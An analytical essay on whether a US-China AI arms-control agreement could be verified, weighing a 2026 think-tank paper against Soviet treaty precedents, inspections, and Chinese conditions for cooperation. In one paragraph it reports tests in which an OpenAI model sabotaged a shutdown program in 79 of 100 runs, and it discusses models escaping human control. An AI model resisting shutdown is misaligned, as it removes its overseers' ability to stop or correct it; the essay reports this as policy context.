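*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China wants an AI agreement for two reasons. In Dodge and Hochberg's view, China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down, and it also intends to break the rules. They predict that the law would largely make companies in the United States obey a treaty, while members of the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did.

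American courts and newspapers would widen this gap, because an American engineer could expose a violation far more safely than a Chinese one.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors would have nothing useful to look at, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote this part of their paper and that they edited it. Elsewhere they argue that a party that cheats on a treaty learns more than an honest one, because the honest party stops working on the technology.

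They would rather deny China the chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people it needs, and have American companies go as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the Western lead in these inputs will last five to ten years, and think strict controls could make it ten. But they concede that current controls leak. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men over an alleged scheme to disguise where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going.

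### How well the Soviet comparison holds

Dodge and Hochberg say that Moscow had an extremely poor record of keeping its arms treaties, and there are good examples of this. The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar where the ABM Treaty banned it, and it expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. The biological weapons example also supports their point about what a cheat can learn.

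But neither of those treaties had inspectors. The INF Treaty did, and the Soviet Union destroyed its declared missiles while Americans watched. Moscow had another reason to comply, since it wanted the American missiles out of Europe. Still, the sceptics do not distinguish treaties that Moscow broke in secret from treaties that let Americans inspect.

Their other precedent is the Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's forces after the First World War. They acknowledge that the other signatories knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act. Better inspection would not have solved that problem, and an AI agreement could fail the same way if neither government was willing to confront the other. Versailles also imposed its limits on a defeated country, while the INF Treaty and New START gave both sides the same rights.

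The two motives attributed to Beijing are also hard to reconcile. If a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations at first restricted mostly American companies, China could gain from it without cheating. The temptation to cheat would come later, once Chinese data centres were large enough to exceed the limit. An agreement could therefore look successful for several years before China's willingness to comply was tested.

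The Soviet Union refused inspectors while it was behind in atomic weapons, and China similarly resists transparency about its smaller nuclear arsenal today. This pattern suggests that if China is behind in AI, it would be more likely to reject deep verification at the start than to accept it and then cheat.

Dodge and Hochberg draw their evidence about China mainly from trade agreements. They say Beijing takes the benefits of these agreements while evading the obligations. They do not discuss the chemical inspections or the border treaty, which China has observed for decades as far as outsiders can tell. They also overrate how firmly American institutions bind Washington. Courts can hold a company to a treaty while the treaty is in force, but they did not stop Trump from leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran.

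Dodge and Hochberg's claim that inspectors would have nothing to count is right about what people do with a finished model. But chips can be counted, and their paper recommends strict controls on them, including those already in circulation. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that an export control works at the point of sale, while inspectors under a treaty would also have to establish what the chips were doing afterwards. That task is harder, and the hardware for it does not yet exist.

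### Regulators who answer to the Party

Chinese regulators cannot act independently of the Communist Party. The Cyberspace Administration of China, for example, is also the office of a Party commission. It was among the agencies that supported the 2024 talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. If the Party's leaders wanted a company to secretly exceed a training limit, the regulator could not stop it and would have strong reason to certify that the company had complied.

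The Soviet Union did not have independent regulators either, but the INF Treaty did not need them because American officers measured the missiles themselves. China's lack of independent regulators is a strong objection to an agreement that relies on each country's own reports, and an argument for using foreign inspectors.

Supporters of an agreement can count China's central control as an advantage. A Chinese leader who decided to comply could order companies, provinces and ministries to cooperate, as Gorbachev ordered his generals, and no opposition party or hostile court could block the order.

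The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how top-down control can fail, since its officers kept their posts and their closed laboratories even after Yeltsin banned the work. Orders from the top may determine what a commercial data centre does, but they are less reliable when the armed forces or the security services have their own programme to protect, and those programmes would worry Washington most.

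### Agreement without trust

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can hold if the checks are good enough to make cheating unattractive, so supporters do not need to show that Beijing is trustworthy. Both governments would still need a reason to want a deal. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, argues that without shared guardrails, the harder each country pursues security through a technological lead, the less secure it may become.

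Fear of losing control of AI could give them another reason. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, called in February for cooperation against catastrophic AI risks.

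This kind of danger could make cheating less tempting than it was with missiles. An extra SS-20 threatened only other countries, but a model that escaped control might first harm the country that trained it. A government that believed this would have reason to restrain its own laboratories whatever its rival did. Dodge and Hochberg also take the danger seriously, and describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown. But they want the United States to go faster because they think a Chinese lead would be worse.

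Whether China would accept and keep an agreement depends mainly on which danger its leaders fear more. Statements about human control do not settle this, because leaders can make them without giving up much. Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons also committed him to little until he accepted inspectors. The think tanks do not speak for the Chinese government. The essay that warned about loss of control also said that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules, which is a claim about China's status as much as about safety.

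### Chinese conditions

Cai sets out three conditions for cooperation. The first is reciprocity, for example in reporting incidents and exchanging methods for testing models. China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone. The second is a scope limited to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The third is that poorer countries take part, so that a few technological powers do not form a closed club.

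Two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing also prefer small steps. Xiao Qian calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing. She worries that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, a mistake that an incident channel could help prevent. Sun Chenghao wants to extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed methods for assessing risk.

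In the newsletter's summary, none of their proposals includes inspectors. Reciprocity is still the condition that best fits the Soviet and Russian cases, in which the most intrusive inspections gave both sides equal access. Moscow was just as sensitive to rules that treated it as an inferior. Cai's wish to include other countries also fits China's practice of accepting inspectors from international organisations.

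The limit on scope would be harder to satisfy. Cai warns against using security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. A compute limit would have to cover civilian data centres and cloud companies, because they have most of the chips. Negotiators might reduce the conflict by monitoring only the largest training runs, but they could not exempt cloud services.

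Chinese suspicion of American motives adds to the difficulty. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more controls on Chinese AI, which came with the November chip restrictions.

Washington might be able to trade away those restrictions. The Soviet Union accepted the INF Treaty partly to remove American missiles from Europe, and China might accept monitoring in return for better chips. But Bessent said there were few Chinese orders even for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy. If Chinese companies can manage with Huawei's chips, the offer is worth less each year. Washington may not want to make it anyway, since the controls are meant to keep China behind.

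### Chinese inspectors in American data centres

Reciprocity would also require the United States to admit Chinese inspectors. It has a precedent for this, since Soviet inspectors once checked vehicles leaving a rocket plant in Utah. But the American government has often backed away from inspections of its own sites, as it did in the INF negotiations and in its 1998 law on chemical weapons inspections.

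AI companies would probably resist inspection harder than Pfizer did when Russian visitors came in 1994. An inspector could steal an AI model by copying its weights onto a few storage drives, whereas a Soviet inspector could not have carried off a Pershing II missile. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones. They also cite Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's AI to attack about thirty organisations in 2025. American intelligence agencies and the armed forces also use commercial data centres, so they would have secrets to protect there.

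An American refusal could therefore end an agreement before anyone found out whether China would keep it. The most likely solution is to limit what inspectors from either country can learn. They might count chips and check seals but never touch the machines that hold a model, just as the monitors in Utah stayed outside the factory. An international body could also send the inspectors, which would suit Beijing, although American companies might still worry about who was on the team.

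### What could take the place of glasnost

Nothing in the 2026 talks suggests that Xi plans to loosen censorship or allow an opposition. The Soviet Union had still done little of either when Gorbachev overruled his officials and accepted the first inspectors in 1986. Xi could make a similar decision, and the clearest sign of one would be an order that made a powerful agency give something up. Marshal Akhromeyev gave such a sign in Stockholm when he announced the inspections he had opposed. Agreeing to a dialogue has not required any Chinese general or security chief to do something comparable.

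The leaders would need people to carry out their decision. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that both governments need agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, and that without them, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The United States had to create a new agency for the INF inspections.

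A shared scare, such as a serious AI accident, might push the leaders to act, but the Soviet precedents are discouraging. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, but Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections the next month. Hotta does not think the Chernobyl disaster was the deciding factor in the Stockholm agreement. Such scares seem to make rivals more willing to arrange to talk quickly in an emergency, which the September agreement already provides for, than to open their secret sites.

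The incident channel may also require what closed states do worst, since warning others about an AI accident means admitting a failure. The Soviet government let inspectors count legal missiles well before it admitted breaking a treaty, and China withheld data from the investigators who went to Wuhan. Outsiders would also be unable to check what a warning left out. China may still use the channel, because a private message to Washington would be less embarrassing than a public one. But if it stays silent after an accident, that would be weak evidence of whether it would admit inspectors to declared data centres on equal terms.

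Inspections limited to listed data centres look like the most realistic substitute for glasnost. Inspectors would learn only whether the chips there had carried out a forbidden training run, and the rest of the country would stay closed. The INF Treaty used a similar list of sites, and China already receives chemical inspectors in a similar way. This arrangement also meets Cai's conditions better than a general right of search would. However, inspectors could not visit undeclared sites, and satellites would miss any that were small enough.

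The first declaration could be the hardest step. An honest Chinese list of chips would have to include any smuggled in violation of American law, and could expose the people who supplied them. The INF Treaty did not have this problem, because owning an SS-20 was legal until the treaty took effect. The United States could offer to count every chip without asking how it got there, but that would mean forgiving violations of the export controls it tightened three days before the Shenzhen summit.
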